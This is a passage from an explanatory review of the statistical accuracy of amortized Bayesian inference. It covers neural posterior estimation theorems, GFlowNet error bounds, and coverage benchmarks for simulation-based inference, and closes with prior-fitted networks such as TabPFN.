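The width of an exact posterior usually shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of observations, so a network error that is harmless at n = 100 can dominate at n = 10,000. In *The Statistical Accuracy of Neural Posterior and Likelihood Estimation*, Frazier, Kelly and colleagues (2024) worked out how the number of simulations, N, must grow with n to prevent this.

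The first theorem shows that the network's posterior concentrates around the parameter values that reproduce the data, at the exact posterior's rate plus a term for the network's error. The second theorem applies when the exact posterior approaches a Gaussian with correct coverage. It shows that the network's posterior approaches the same Gaussian if the network's error shrinks faster than the Gaussian's width. In both theorems, the exact posterior is conditioned on chosen summaries of the data, such as means or quantiles, so information the summaries discard doesn't count as error.

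The theorems have several assumptions:

- The summaries of real and simulated data must settle around their means without very heavy tails.
- Some parameter value must let the simulator reproduce the observed summaries, a condition called compatibility.
- The prior must put enough probability near that value.
- Both the exact and the approximate posterior must change smoothly with the summaries.
- The network's expected KL divergence, at the value that the observed summaries approach, must fall to zero as N grows.

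The last assumption is the main difficulty, because it assumes accuracy near the observed data, which a user would want a theorem to prove. Frazier and colleagues consider it natural because training minimizes this kind of divergence, but they acknowledge that it can be cumbersome to check.

To calculate the number of simulations needed, N, they also had to assume how fast the network learns. They chose the fastest rate that any method can guarantee for posteriors of smoothness β, which is roughly the number of derivatives the density has. At this rate, N must grow at least like n^((2β + d)/(2β)), times a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of parameters plus the number of summaries. They know of no theorem showing that the usual neural networks or normalizing flows achieve this rate.

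With 5 parameters, 10 summaries, β = 10 and 1,000 observations, the paper gives a minimum of 178,000 simulations, compared with the roughly 10,000 that researchers often use. That figure is 1,000^1.75 and omits a factor of log n, which would raise it to about 1.2 million. An unknown constant multiplies both figures, so the formula is a better guide to how the requirement grows than to how many simulations a particular project needs.

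Neural posterior estimation can still require fewer simulations than approximate Bayesian computation, an older method that keeps only the simulations whose summaries fall close to the observed ones. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the older method needs about n^(k/2) simulations for k parameters. If the posterior is smooth enough, neural posterior estimation needs about n^(3/2) for any k, which is a better rate when there are more than three parameters.

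Frazier and colleagues tested the link between N and n on a model of microscopic flaws in steel. They fixed the true rate of flaws at 100, generated 100 datasets of n = 1,000 observations each, and checked how often the 80 percent credible intervals contained the true rate. With N = 1,000 simulations, the intervals contained the true rate 97 percent of the time, so the posteriors were much too wide. With N = n², or a million simulations, they contained it 80 percent of the time.

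Too few simulations can also produce the opposite error, intervals that miss the true value too often. In a second model, with four parameters and seven summaries, the hardest parameter to estimate controls how skewed the data are. With only 100 observations, the 80 percent intervals for this parameter contained the true value in 26 percent of runs at N = 1,000 and 58 percent at N = 10,000. The 90 percent intervals from the same runs contained it at least 96 percent of the time. These figures are for one true parameter value, whereas expected coverage averages over the prior.

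When compatibility fails, extra simulations may not help at all. Frazier and colleagues used a time-series model whose variance cannot be below 1, and gave the network summaries with a variance of either 0.99 or 0.01. More simulations brought the network closer to the exact posterior at 0.99 but not at 0.01.

### Training that provably reaches the minimum

The results of Frazier and colleagues assume that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the simulated data. McNamara, Loper and Regier prove in *Globally Convergent Variational Inference* that gradient descent gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss for one idealized kind of network.

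The first step of the proof assumes that the network outputs the natural parameters of a distribution from an exponential family, such as a Gaussian or Beta. The forward KL divergence is then strictly convex in those parameters, so if training could adjust them directly for each dataset, the loss would have at most one minimum.

However, training adjusts the network's weights, and the loss is not convex in those weights. The second step of the argument uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one input changes the outputs for all the others. The wider a network with one hidden layer is, the less each weight moves during training and the less this kernel changes. In the limit of infinite width, the outputs change as if training adjusted them directly, and the loss is convex in the outputs. With enough training, the infinitely wide network reaches a loss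 within any chosen tolerance of the minimum.

The theorem requires data with a bounded range, a positive definite kernel, and bounded gradients. It also assumes continuous gradient descent on the exact average loss, as if simulations were unlimited, instead of ordinary training steps. It gives no convergence rate in terms of network width, so nobody can use it to decide whether 1,000 hidden units are enough.

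The minimum is also only the best member of the chosen family for each dataset, so it can still differ from the exact posterior by the approximation gap. For the thrown ball, a Gaussian network that reached the minimum would still return the wide bell curve between the two peaks. Normalizing flows can represent both peaks, but they are not generally exponential families, so the convexity argument doesn't cover them.

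The experiments suggest that the idealization describes some finite networks fairly well. In a small problem about angles, a network with 1,024 hidden units had nearly the same loss on new data as a version that was linear in its weights, as the theory predicts for very wide networks. Another experiment used a different architecture to find the centres of five clusters, with a prior that fixes which centre is which. Training on forward KL put the centres in the right order in all 100 runs. Training on the ELBO did so in only 2 or 3, because it got stuck in solutions that had the right centres in the wrong order. This is good evidence that forward KL avoids one well-known failure, though the problems are small and the theorem doesn't cover the networks used for clustering.

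### Zero loss in a GFlowNet

GFlowNets build an object in steps, so their guarantee takes a different form. For example, a GFlowNet might build a causal diagram with two possible arrows, A and B. It starts with neither and at each step either adds a missing arrow or stops. The scores, prior × likelihood, might be 1 for no arrows, 2 for A alone, 3 for B alone and 4 for both.

It helps to picture 10 units of flow, the total of the scores, leaving the starting point. Each finished diagram must receive its score, and at every unfinished stage the flow in must equal the flow out. This requirement is the balance condition. The diagram with both arrows can grow in either order, so let each order carry 2 of its 4 units. The stage with only A then receives 4 units, of which 2 stop there and 2 continue. The stage with only B receives 5, of which 3 stop and 2 continue. The step probabilities are the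 shares of flow:

| Current arrows | Stop | Add A | Add B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |

The sampler produces both arrows with probability 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, exactly its share of the total score.

The general proof is almost as short. A common version, trajectory balance, requires the following for every route to every finished object x:

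Z × forward probability of the route = score of x × backward probability of the route

Here Z is a learned number, and the backward probabilities divide each object's score among the routes that lead to it, so they add up to 1 for each object. Summing the equation over all routes to an object x gives Z × (probability of producing x) = score of x. Summing again over all objects shows that Z is the total score. Each object's probability is therefore its score divided by the total, which is the exact posterior. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio of the equation's two sides, so a loss of zero on every route guarantees exact sampling.

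"Every route" is a demanding condition. A diagram with all 20 possible arrows can be reached by about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ routes, one for each order of adding the arrows. Training can visit only a tiny fraction of these, and the loss on the others is unknown.

### When the loss is not zero

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sampling error by the average training loss. For trajectory balance, their result implies

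forward KL + reverse KL ≤ 2√(2 × C × loss)

where the loss is half the average squared log ratio. C is a coverage factor, and it is large if training rarely visits the routes on which the sampler and the target disagree. If the log ratio is typically 0.1, the loss is 0.005. The bound is then 0.2 nats for C = 1 and 20 nats for C = 10,000. If training never visits some route where the two disagree, C is infinite and the bound is empty. Hu and colleagues note that the distribution of these disagreements is unavailable in practice, so a low loss alone can't show that a sampler is accurate.

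The theorems also bound the loss after T training steps. Under smoothness and coverage assumptions, part of the bound falls as 1/T. The rest is a squared residual that training cannot remove because the network's parameters can't express the needed correction. The residual is zero for a lookup table with a separate entry for every stage or step, but such a table is impractical for the large problems that GFlowNets address. For a neural network, the residual's size is generally unknown.

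Limiting the error on the worst route gives a bound without the coverage factor. In *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) prove that if the log ratio is at most c in size on every route, the total variation distance is at most 1 − exp(−2c). For c = 0.1, this is 18 percent. Some GFlowNets check the balance of individual steps instead, and their errors can accumulate along a route. If the limit of 0.1 applies to each step and routes have up to 20 steps, the bound rises to 98 percent, which is nearly useless. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) contains similar worst-route bounds and describes them as often impractical for measuring how close a sampler is to its target.

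Because nobody can check every route, Lei and colleagues also offer a certificate based on random samples. It requires routes from both the trained sampler and the exact target, but anyone who could sample from the exact target would usually not need the network. For large problems, Lei and colleagues replace the target with a stored collection of the highest-scoring objects found so far. The certificate then applies only within that collection, so it cannot show whether the search missed an important object.

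Lei and colleagues show that the reverse implication also fails, because an accurate sampler can have a very large loss somewhere. Suppose a million objects should be equally likely, but the network gives one of them a millionth of its proper flow. The total variation distance is only about one in a million, while the squared log ratio on the route to that object is 191. Here the training loss is better than total variation at revealing the neglected object, but only if training visits that route.

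An imbalance distorts the sampled distribution more where more flow passes. *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) derives bounds on the effect of extra flow entering one part of the network. Suppose a sampler makes ten binary choices and should produce 1,024 objects with equal probability. If one of the first two branches receives 10 percent too much flow, the bounds put the total variation distance from the correct distribution between 2.4 and 4.8 percent. If a single finished object receives 10 percent too much, the distance is about 0.01 percent. An ordinary step-by-step loss penalizes the two errors equally, so da Silva and colleagues gave more weight to steps with fewer finished objects downstream. This sped up training on two of four test problems and made little difference on the other two.

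Some architectures can't reach zero loss. Many GFlowNets that build graphs choose their steps with graph neural networks, and the standard kind can't distinguish certain additions to a graph, even when they lead to different results. In one experiment, two such results had scores of 0.1 and 0.9, but the network could only give them equal probability throughout training. A version that also received a description of each resulting graph learned the correct proportions.

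The usual performance measures also don't reliably expose a wrong sampler. Da Silva and colleagues tested two variants trained without forcing the final flows to match the scores, which means they can reach zero loss with the wrong distribution. A popular accuracy measure, which compares the average score of the samples with the target's average, gave both variants 100 percent and the sound baseline between 81 and 97 percent. Comparing the sampler's probabilities with the scores inside small random groups of objects worked much better. On two problems where total variation could be computed, this measure's rank correlation with it was 0.99 and 0.90.

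### MCMC and the limits of any fast method

MCMC is guaranteed to be exact in the long run on the dataset at hand, whatever the prior and whatever other datasets exist. However, as Fard (2025) explains, a chain mixes slowly when regions of low probability separate the posterior's peaks. In the simplest version of MCMC, a proposed step from a peak into a region a billion times less probable has a one in a billion chance of being accepted. The theorem still holds for such a chain, but it doesn't limit how long convergence can take, so an analyst could run the chain for weeks and see only one peak.

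No method can be both fast and accurate on every problem, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. Dagum and Luby state in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (1997) that approximating a conditional probability "in any sense" is NP-hard, even with a single observed variable. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The result applies to belief networks, which are models of variables that depend on one another, and it requires that some conditional probabilities may be arbitrarily close to 0. Dagum and Luby had published an earlier hardness result in *Approximating probabilistic inference in Bayesian belief networks is NP-hard* (1993).

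Even a rough approximation of a posterior can be hard to compute. Consider a lamp wired to 100 switches, each on or off with equal probability, that lights for only one combination. The wiring is known, but working out the combination from it is hard. If we observe that the lamp is lit, the posterior probability that the first switch is on is either 0 or 1, so an estimate within 0.4 of the truth reveals its setting. One such estimate for each switch gives the whole combination. A method that returns posterior samples would also solve the puzzle, because a single exact sample is the combination. But Princeton LIPS's *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under standard assumptions, some other distributions are easy to sample from even though their probabilities are hard to compute.

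This limit also applies to amortized inference. Because a network can be trained for a long time before it is used, ruling out one that solves all such puzzles requires a somewhat stronger conjecture, that no moderately sized circuits can solve them all. Computer scientists widely believe this conjecture too.

The hardness result concerns the worst case, so a network can still be very accurate on average. In the puzzle, the lamp lights in one out of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) simulations. The training simulations would practically never include a lit lamp, and the network's average loss could be almost zero even if its answer in that case were useless. The theorem doesn't establish whether practical problems contain anything this hard, which is an empirical question.

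### Which assumptions can anyone check?

The assumptions that are easy to check for a trained network are mostly about its design. Checking the assumptions about its accuracy usually requires the exact posterior, or something close to it.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Can anyone check them for a trained network? |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest log loss gives the exact posterior | Unlimited simulations, an unrestricted class of functions, a global minimum | No. Researchers can measure the remaining error only where they have a reference posterior |
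| Estimation error falls like 1/M (Hülskamp and colleagues) | Conditions from classical learning theory | Partly, by comparing networks trained on different numbers of datasets. The other two errors stay unknown |
| Neural posterior estimation concentrates and approaches the right Gaussian (Frazier and colleagues) | Compatible and well-behaved summaries, a smooth posterior, network error that shrinks fast enough | Partly. Simulations can expose incompatible summaries, but no theorem gives the error rate for the usual networks |
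| Training reaches the best member of the family (*Globally Convergent Variational Inference*) | One infinitely wide hidden layer, an exponential family, bounded data, exact gradients | The family and architecture are easy to check. No real network is infinitely wide |
| Zero GFlowNet loss gives exact sampling | Balance on every route | Only in problems small enough to list every route |
| A small average GFlowNet loss gives a small error (Hu and colleagues) | Training covers the routes where sampler and target disagree | Not without knowing the target distribution |
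| A small worst-case GFlowNet loss gives a small error (Lei and colleagues) | A limit on the loss of every route | Not in large problems. The sampling version needs draws from the exact target |
| MCMC converges to the exact posterior | A chain that can reach every region, run without limit | This involves no trained network. An analyst can often verify the chain's design, but not that a finite run was long enough |

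## How often are simulation-based posteriors overconfident?

Researchers can measure a network's expected coverage using only more simulations, whereas no convergence theorem can show whether a network trained on 10,000 simulations gives credible regions that are too small. They have measured coverage mainly on test problems rather than in published analyses, so the results show when overconfidence appears but not what share of scientific findings it affects.

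### What the network learns

In neural posterior estimation, the method used above for the coin and the thrown ball, the network learns the posterior itself and can sample from it directly. Two other methods use the same kind of simulated pairs.

In neural likelihood estimation, the network learns the density of the data given the parameter, which stands in for a likelihood that has no explicit formula. The analyst combines this learned likelihood with the prior and runs MCMC for each new dataset. The MCMC step makes this method slower, but the analyst can change the prior without retraining the network.

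Neural ratio estimation uses a classifier. Half of its training pairs are genuine, and the other half are shuffled, so that each parameter comes with data from a different one. The classifier outputs the probability, d, that a pair is genuine. For the best possible classifier, d/(1 − d) equals the likelihood divided by the evidence, and therefore

posterior = prior × d/(1 − d)

For 7 heads in ten tosses, a perfect classifier would output 0.746 for a bias of 0.7. The ratio 0.746/(1 − 0.746) is 2.94, which is the density of Beta(8,4) at 0.7. For a bias of 0.3, the classifier would output 0.09, and the density is 0.10. As before, drawing samples requires MCMC.

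*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, a doctoral thesis (Delaunoy, 2024), applies these three methods and a diffusion model to a simulated falling feather. All four trained on the same 10,000 simulations and gave similar posteriors for gravity and drag, with some visible differences.

Each of the three methods can be amortized or sequential. Amortized training draws parameters from the whole prior, so the network works for any dataset. Sequential training is for one observed dataset and proceeds in rounds. The first round draws parameters from the prior, and each later round draws them from the previous round's approximate posterior, so the simulations concentrate where the posterior seems to be. This takes fewer simulations, but early errors can reinforce themselves. If the first round wrongly gives a region almost no probability, later rounds will run hardly any simulations there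 to correct the mistake.

### The benchmark that raised the alarm

In *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) tested seven methods on seven problems. Two methods were amortized (neural posterior and ratio estimation), and three were sequential (posterior, likelihood and ratio estimation). The other two were forms of approximate Bayesian computation, which keeps the simulations that resemble the observed data. The problems were an artificial problem called SLCP, particle collisions, an epidemic on a grid, a queue, predators and prey, streams of stars disturbed by dark matter, and gravitational waves from colliding black holes. They gave each method between 1,024 and 131,072 simulations.

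To compute coverage, Hermans and colleagues evaluated each approximate posterior on a fine grid of parameter values. They then found the density threshold above which the grid points together held the stated probability, such as 95 percent. Those points form the smallest credible region at that level. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of parameters, so they inferred at most three.

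Hermans and colleagues trained five amortized networks for each simulation budget and tested them on at least 5,000 new simulations, often 100,000. The non-amortized methods needed a new run for every test dataset, so they were tested on only 300. At that sample size, an estimate of 95 percent coverage has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, enough to hide a small shortfall. Even so, these methods took an average of 2,800 CPU days to evaluate, compared with 200 for the amortized ones, and the two astronomy problems required too much computation to test. For the star-stream problem, 300 runs at the largest budget would have required 39 million simulations, or about 49 years on one processor core.

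Every method was overconfident on at least one problem. Overconfidence tended to be worse with few simulations and with methods that handle one dataset at a time, even though sequential training is meant to reduce the number of simulations needed. Running many simulations did not guarantee good coverage either. Approximate Bayesian computation was also overconfident, although it doesn't use a neural network to approximate the posterior. Its acceptance threshold lets in simulations that match the data only loosely, which can shift the posterior, and its credible regions are unreliable when few samples are accepted.

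Hermans and colleagues averaged the posteriors of five networks trained on the same simulations. The average consistently had higher coverage than a typical single network, probably because disagreement between the networks widens it. If five Gaussian posteriors each have a standard deviation of 1, and their centres also have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging can't remove an error that all five networks share, and some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a different random resample of the simulations did not always raise coverage, perhaps because each network had fewer distinct simulations to learn from.

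The result is serious but easy to overstate, because a method that fails on one problem in seven may still have good coverage on the other six. The label "overconfident" also covers errors of very different sizes. Delaunoy, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Simulation-based Inference for Conservative Posteriors*, call a posterior overconfident if its coverage falls short at even one credibility level, so a 95 percent region with 94.9 percent coverage would be enough.

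For scientists choosing between amortized and sequential methods, the difference in how much computation checking takes may matter more than the failures. Scientists can test an amortized network on thousands of simulated datasets without retraining it, and the network they test is the one that will analyse the real data. Repeated runs of a sequential method test only the training procedure, not the particular posterior that a scientist wants to publish. Hermans and colleagues therefore recommend amortized methods for sensitive applications.

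### Is it safer to be too wide?

Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence because science often advances by ruling things out. If a credible region is too small, researchers may exclude the correct value and then look in the wrong place, whereas a region that is too large only leaves some wrong values unexcluded. A posterior is called conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level.

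*Towards Reliable Simulation-Based Inference with Balanced Neural Ratio Estimation* (Delaunoy, Hermans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the search for dark matter. Many models describe the dark matter particle by a single mass, which is low for warm or hot dark matter and high for cold. An overconfident posterior that favours high masses could wrongly rule out the sterile neutrino, a much-studied candidate for warm dark matter.

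This argument would also favour a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior, since its expected coverage is perfect. Hermans and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend also measuring how informative the posterior is. One such measure is the average log density that the approximate posterior assigns to the true parameter, which is the negative of the training loss in neural posterior estimation.

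A posterior that is too wide can also be dangerous when people use it to decide whether to act. Suppose engineers start with a 1 percent probability that a dam is leaking faster than its safe limit, and new readings raise the exact posterior probability to 60 percent. An approximation halfway between the prior and the exact posterior gives about 30 percent. Its credible regions may be wide, but engineers who evacuate at 50 percent would leave people below the dam. The argument for conservative posteriors is convincing when the task is to exclude parameter values, but it doesn't apply to every estimate of risk.

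### Training against overconfidence

Delaunoy and colleagues (2022) changed how the classifier in ratio estimation trains. They call a classifier balanced if its average output on genuine pairs and its average output on shuffled pairs add up to 1. The exact classifier is balanced, so the condition doesn't exclude it. Their training loss includes a penalty of 100 times the squared difference between this sum and 1.

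A small example shows why this discourages overconfidence. A hidden switch is equally likely to be up or down, and a sensor reads its position correctly 80 percent of the time. The exact posterior therefore gives the position on the sensor a probability of 80 percent. The table shows the penalty for this posterior and three others:

| Probability given to the sensor's reading | Average output, genuine pairs | Average output, shuffled pairs | Penalty |
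|---|---|---|---|
| 95% (overconfident) | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.72 |
| 80% (exact) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 65% (underconfident) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| 50% (the prior) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The overconfident and underconfident posteriors are equally far from the exact one, but the penalty is about 14 times as large for the overconfident posterior. The penalty is zero for the prior, so only the ordinary classification loss stops the network from returning it.

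Delaunoy and colleagues prove that a balanced classifier is less confident than the exact one on average, where the average is of the ratio between the exact output and the classifier's output. A few large ratios can dominate this average. In the switch example, a classifier is balanced if it outputs 0.715 when the sensor matches the switch and 0.1 when it doesn't, but its posterior, rescaled to add up to 1, gives the sensor's reading a probability of 96 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out overconfidence even on average, and Delaunoy and colleagues stress that it gives no guarantee for a single inference. In practice, training also only approximates the balance condition, because it estimates the two averages in that condition from small batches.

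In experiments, ordinary ratio estimation was often overconfident, especially with few simulations, while the balanced version was conservative on every problem and at every budget from 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. The balanced version gave less informative posteriors at small budgets, but this loss shrank as the number of simulations grew. Its results also depended on the weight of the penalty. On the particle collision problem with 1,024 simulations, the posteriors changed from overconfident to conservative at a weight of about 25 and collapsed to the prior at weights of about 1,000 and above.

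The 2023 paper extended balancing to neural posterior estimation and to another form of ratio estimation. Most of the results were again conservative, but every method, including the original balanced one, was overconfident on a problem called Two Moons, whose posterior has two crescent-shaped parts. Normalizing flows also struggled to meet the balance condition on two problems when there were few training simulations. Delaunoy and colleagues suspect this is because a flow has to learn the prior from examples, whereas ratio estimation multiplies by the known prior. Starting the flow close to the prior reduced the imbalance.

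*Calibrating Neural Simulation-Based Inference with Differentiable Coverage Probability* (Falkiewicz, Takeishi and colleagues, 2023) adds a coverage term to the training loss. For each simulated pair of parameters and data, the method computes how much of the approximate posterior's probability lies at parameter values less likely than the true one. A share near 0 means the true value is far out in the tail. If the posteriors are calibrated, the shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a batch of four pairs, the method sorts the shares and compares them with 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Shares of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6 are all too low, a sign of overconfidence, and their mean squared difference from the targets is 0.17. Training adds five times this number to the loss. The conservative version penalizes only shares that are too low.

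Falkiewicz and colleagues tested this version on six problems, with eight simulation budgets for each. With ratio estimation, the posteriors were conservative except on SLCP with 1,024 simulations. They were usually more informative than balanced ones and nearly as informative as those from ordinary training. With neural posterior estimation, the method failed on gravitational waves at every budget. Falkiewicz and colleagues say a heavier penalty would easily fix this. The version that aims for exact calibration worked on only some of the problems. Training took about twice as long on a GPU.

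### When simulations are scarce

With very few simulations, many networks fit the training data equally well but give different answers on new data. An ordinary method uses only one of them, so its answer doesn't account for these differences. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights and averages the answers of networks drawn from that distribution.

That distribution also needs a prior, and the usual choice, independent Gaussians for all the weights, gives a badly calibrated average before training. Delaunoy, de la Brassinne Bonardeaux and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Budget Simulation-Based Inference with Bayesian Neural Networks*, tuned the prior on the weights so that the untrained average is close to the simulator's own prior over the parameters, which has perfect coverage. The network's initial estimate therefore adds almost no information about the parameters,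 and training narrows it only as the simulations justify.

In the 2024 paper, posteriors were conservative with as few as about ten simulations. But in the thesis that includes this work, Delaunoy reports that coverage was sometimes slightly too low and that conservative results are "not strictly guaranteed". According to the thesis, the method may also need orders of magnitude more simulations to become as informative as ordinary neural posterior estimation. Giving the prior over weights only a hundredth of its normal influence speeds up learning but sometimes brings the overconfidence back.

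Delaunoy and colleagues also tried the method on a problem where simulations really are scarce: inferring the density of matter in the universe and how strongly it clumps. The full set of 44,100 simulations had taken more than 35 million CPU hours, or about 800 hours each. They trained on up to 1,800 simulations and kept 200 for testing. A single ordinary network was overconfident when trained on few simulations, while the Bayesian network was conservative and more informative. A few hundred simulations were enough for useful posteriors.

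This is encouraging, but the evidence is more limited than the evidence from the benchmarks. Delaunoy and colleagues got reasonable accuracy only with the reduced prior, a setting that sometimes produces overconfident posteriors. With 200 test simulations, the margin of error on 95 percent coverage is about 3 percentage points, so having few simulations limits the checking as much as the training. They also only approximated the distribution over weights, using a simple form of variational inference, and each posterior estimate requires averaging over 100 networks.

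### What the 2026 results look like

Scientists now routinely measure expected coverage. *Tracing the Cosmic Origins* (2026), which reconstructs the density of the early universe from later observations, uses this test because a comparison with MCMC would require too much computation.

An analyst whose network fails the test can also correct its credible regions after training. If the 95 percent regions contain the truth 88 percent of the time and the 99 percent regions contain it 95 percent of the time, the analyst can report the 99 percent regions as 95 percent ones. This corrects the regions but leaves the posterior itself unchanged. Delaunoy also describes a related technique, conformal prediction, which guarantees coverage even with a limited number of test simulations. The guarantee is again about average coverage. For rich kinds of data, no method can guarantee coverage for each individual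 observation without assumptions about how the data are distributed.

Delaunoy also notes in the thesis that a posterior can be conservative on one scale and overconfident on another. If a parameter's posterior is a standard Gaussian, its smallest 95 percent region runs from −1.95 to 1.95, so the exponential of the parameter lies between 0.14 and 7.02. But if the analyst works directly with the exponential, the smallest region runs from 0.03 to 5.23. If the exponential's true value is 6, it is inside the first region but outside the second. Delaunoy suggests that scientists choose a scale on which a flat distribution matches what experts in the field would call uncertain.

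Nautival, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *OneFlowSBI*, use a network that learns the joint distribution of parameters and data, so it can return the posterior, the likelihood or the distribution of any subset of the variables. They trained it on 30,000 simulations for each of ten standard problems and checked its credible intervals on 1,000 new simulations per problem. Coverage was close to the stated level on eight of the ten. It was slightly low on a problem with raw binary data and clearly low on a version of SLCP with distractors, where 92 of the 100 observed numbers are noise unrelated to the parameters.

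This looks much better than the 2021 results, and Two Moons was among the eight problems with good coverage, but the results aren't directly comparable. Most of the problems differ, and Nautival and colleagues checked an interval for each parameter separately, while Hermans and colleagues checked regions for all the inferred parameters together. A network can get every separate interval right and still misjudge how the parameters depend on one another.

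Nautival and colleagues attribute the failure on the distractor problem mainly to the breadth of their network's task, which includes learning to generate the 92 noise values that an ordinary posterior network only receives as input. That is plausible, but their accuracy results don't clearly support it. They trained a classifier to distinguish each method's samples from those of a reference posterior, so 50 percent accuracy would mean the two are indistinguishable. The classifier was right 88.7 percent of the time for their network and 89.7 percent for ordinary neural posterior estimation. Both posteriors were therefore poor, even though the ordinary network never had to generate the noise. They don't report the ordinary network's coverage, which would test the explanation more directly.

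The same classifier showed large errors on three of the eight problems where coverage was good. It was right 72 percent of the time for the predator-prey model, 75 percent for the original SLCP and 80 percent for an epidemic model. On the other five, it was right 51 to 58 percent of the time, so the network's posteriors were close to the reference ones.

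## How closely do prior-fitted networks track the exact Bayesian prediction?

Prior-fitted networks have an easier target than the networks in the last section because they output the distribution of one unknown label instead of a joint posterior over several parameters. With three classes, three probabilities can express any answer, so the output family causes no approximation gap. In the few cases where researchers could compare the networks with an exact or nearly exact prediction, they were very close on average. The remaining error is concentrated on a small share of inputs, and part of it shrinks only slowly with more training.

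### How training works

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced prior-fitted networks. At each training step, a program draws a new random dataset from the prior and hides some of the labels. The network receives the labelled rows, called the context, and the features of the other rows, called queries. For each query it outputs a distribution over the hidden label, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss. After training, the weights stay fixed, and users supply their own table as the context.

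The network is a transformer, which uses attention to update its representation of each row with weighted averages of other rows. It doesn't encode row positions, so the order of the rows doesn't matter. Queries draw on the context but not on one another. For numerical labels, Müller and colleagues represented predictions with a histogram whose bars are equally probable under the prior.

TabPFN and TabICL apply this method to ordinary tables. To generate a table, their priors draw a random causal graph and a random function for each node, then pass noise through the graph. Some nodes become the features and another becomes the label. The first TabPFN took half of its datasets from such graphs and half from random neural networks. TabICL uses graphs with neural functions for 70 percent of its datasets and graphs with decision trees for the rest. For numerical labels, TabPFN predicts the probabilities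 of histogram bars, while TabICL predicts quantiles, according to *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

### Which prediction counts as exact?

The exact Bayesian prediction can differ depending on whether we count a row's feature values as evidence about the kind of dataset it came from. Suppose there are two equally likely kinds. In the first, 20 percent of labels are positive and 20 percent of rows have a high feature value. In the second, both figures are 80 percent. Within each kind, the feature has no effect on the label. Before we see any labelled rows, averaging equally over the two kinds gives a row with a high value a 50 percent probability of a positive label. But if we count the high value as evidence, the probability of the second kind rises to 80 percent, and the probability of a positive label becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or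 68 percent.

Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026) show in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* that the ordinary procedure trains networks to approximate the second answer, although earlier papers had assumed the first. The two answers are equal if the prior draws the feature distribution independently of the labelling rule. Causal-graph priors generally don't, because one random graph determines both. Kobialka and colleagues trained TabICL on a small prior for which they could compute both answers. With two labelled rows as context, its predictions followed the second answer, which uses the query's features.

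The difference disappears for typical queries as the context grows, if the posterior concentrates. Until then, anyone who compares a network with the wrong formula will measure an error that comes from the formula rather than the network.

### What the early comparisons showed

Müller and colleagues first tested prior-fitted networks on Gaussian processes, distributions over functions with an exact formula for the prediction. Given two observed points, the network's mean and intervals were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones. On datasets of up to 2,000 examples, its loss was close to that of the exact prediction and got closer with more training. These tests compare the network directly with the right answer, but the exact formula makes a network largely unnecessary for this prior.

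They then gave the Gaussian process unknown settings, such as how smooth the functions are, so the exact prediction no longer had a formula. They could still rank methods by average loss, and the network beat both a common approximation and NUTS, a widely used MCMC sampler. It was more than 200 times faster than the approximation and 1,000 to 8,000 times faster than NUTS.

Hülskamp and colleagues point out that an MCMC run with a higher average loss than the network can't have reached the exact answer, so it can't serve as a reference posterior for measuring the network's remaining error. They add that the early tests had few features and small contexts, and that none used a current architecture at scale. They also believe that inconsistencies in the released code limit what some of the experiments show.

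*Universal priors* (2026) also used very simple priors, with only 2, 5 or 10 candidate distributions, so that the exact Bayesian estimator was easy to compute. The distance between a pretrained transformer's estimates and the exact estimates was small relative to the exact estimator's regret, which is its excess error from not knowing which candidate produced the data.

However, the original architecture can fail on a problem as simple as predicting a coin toss. In *Position*, a paper arguing that prior-fitted networks are the future of Bayesian prediction, Müller, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave such a network contexts that contained only heads. Under a uniform prior, the exact probability of another head is 0.667 after one head and 0.990 after a hundred. The network could not reproduce this because it averages over the rows, and the average of identical rows doesn't depend on how many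 there are. For the same reason, it must give the same forecast after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 70 in 100, where the exact answers are 0.667 and 0.696. Training cannot correct this, but the second version of TabPFN works around it by adding random noise features to the rows.

### Why a fixed network improves with more data

The first TabPFN was trained on contexts of at most 1,023 rows, yet its predictions continue to improve on larger tables. Bayesian theory doesn't explain this improvement. An exact posterior predictive distribution converges, under suitable conditions, to the best approximation its prior allows, but the network wasn't trained to match any posterior at these larger sizes. Nagler (2023), in *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, instead treats the trained network as a fixed formula that turns a dataset into a prediction. Its error then consists of variance,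 which is how much the prediction changes between random datasets of the same size, and bias, which is the difference between the average of those predictions and the true probability.

Nagler proves that if replacing one row in n changes the prediction by at most a constant times n^(−α), then with high probability the prediction stays within about n^(1/2 − α) of its average. Its variance therefore vanishes as n grows if α is above 1/2. In a transformer with bounded inputs and weights, attention spreads over all the rows, so each row's share is about 1/n. That makes α equal to 1, and the variance falls like 1/n.

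Nothing in this argument depends on what the network has learned. A transformer with random weights would also give steadier predictions on larger tables.

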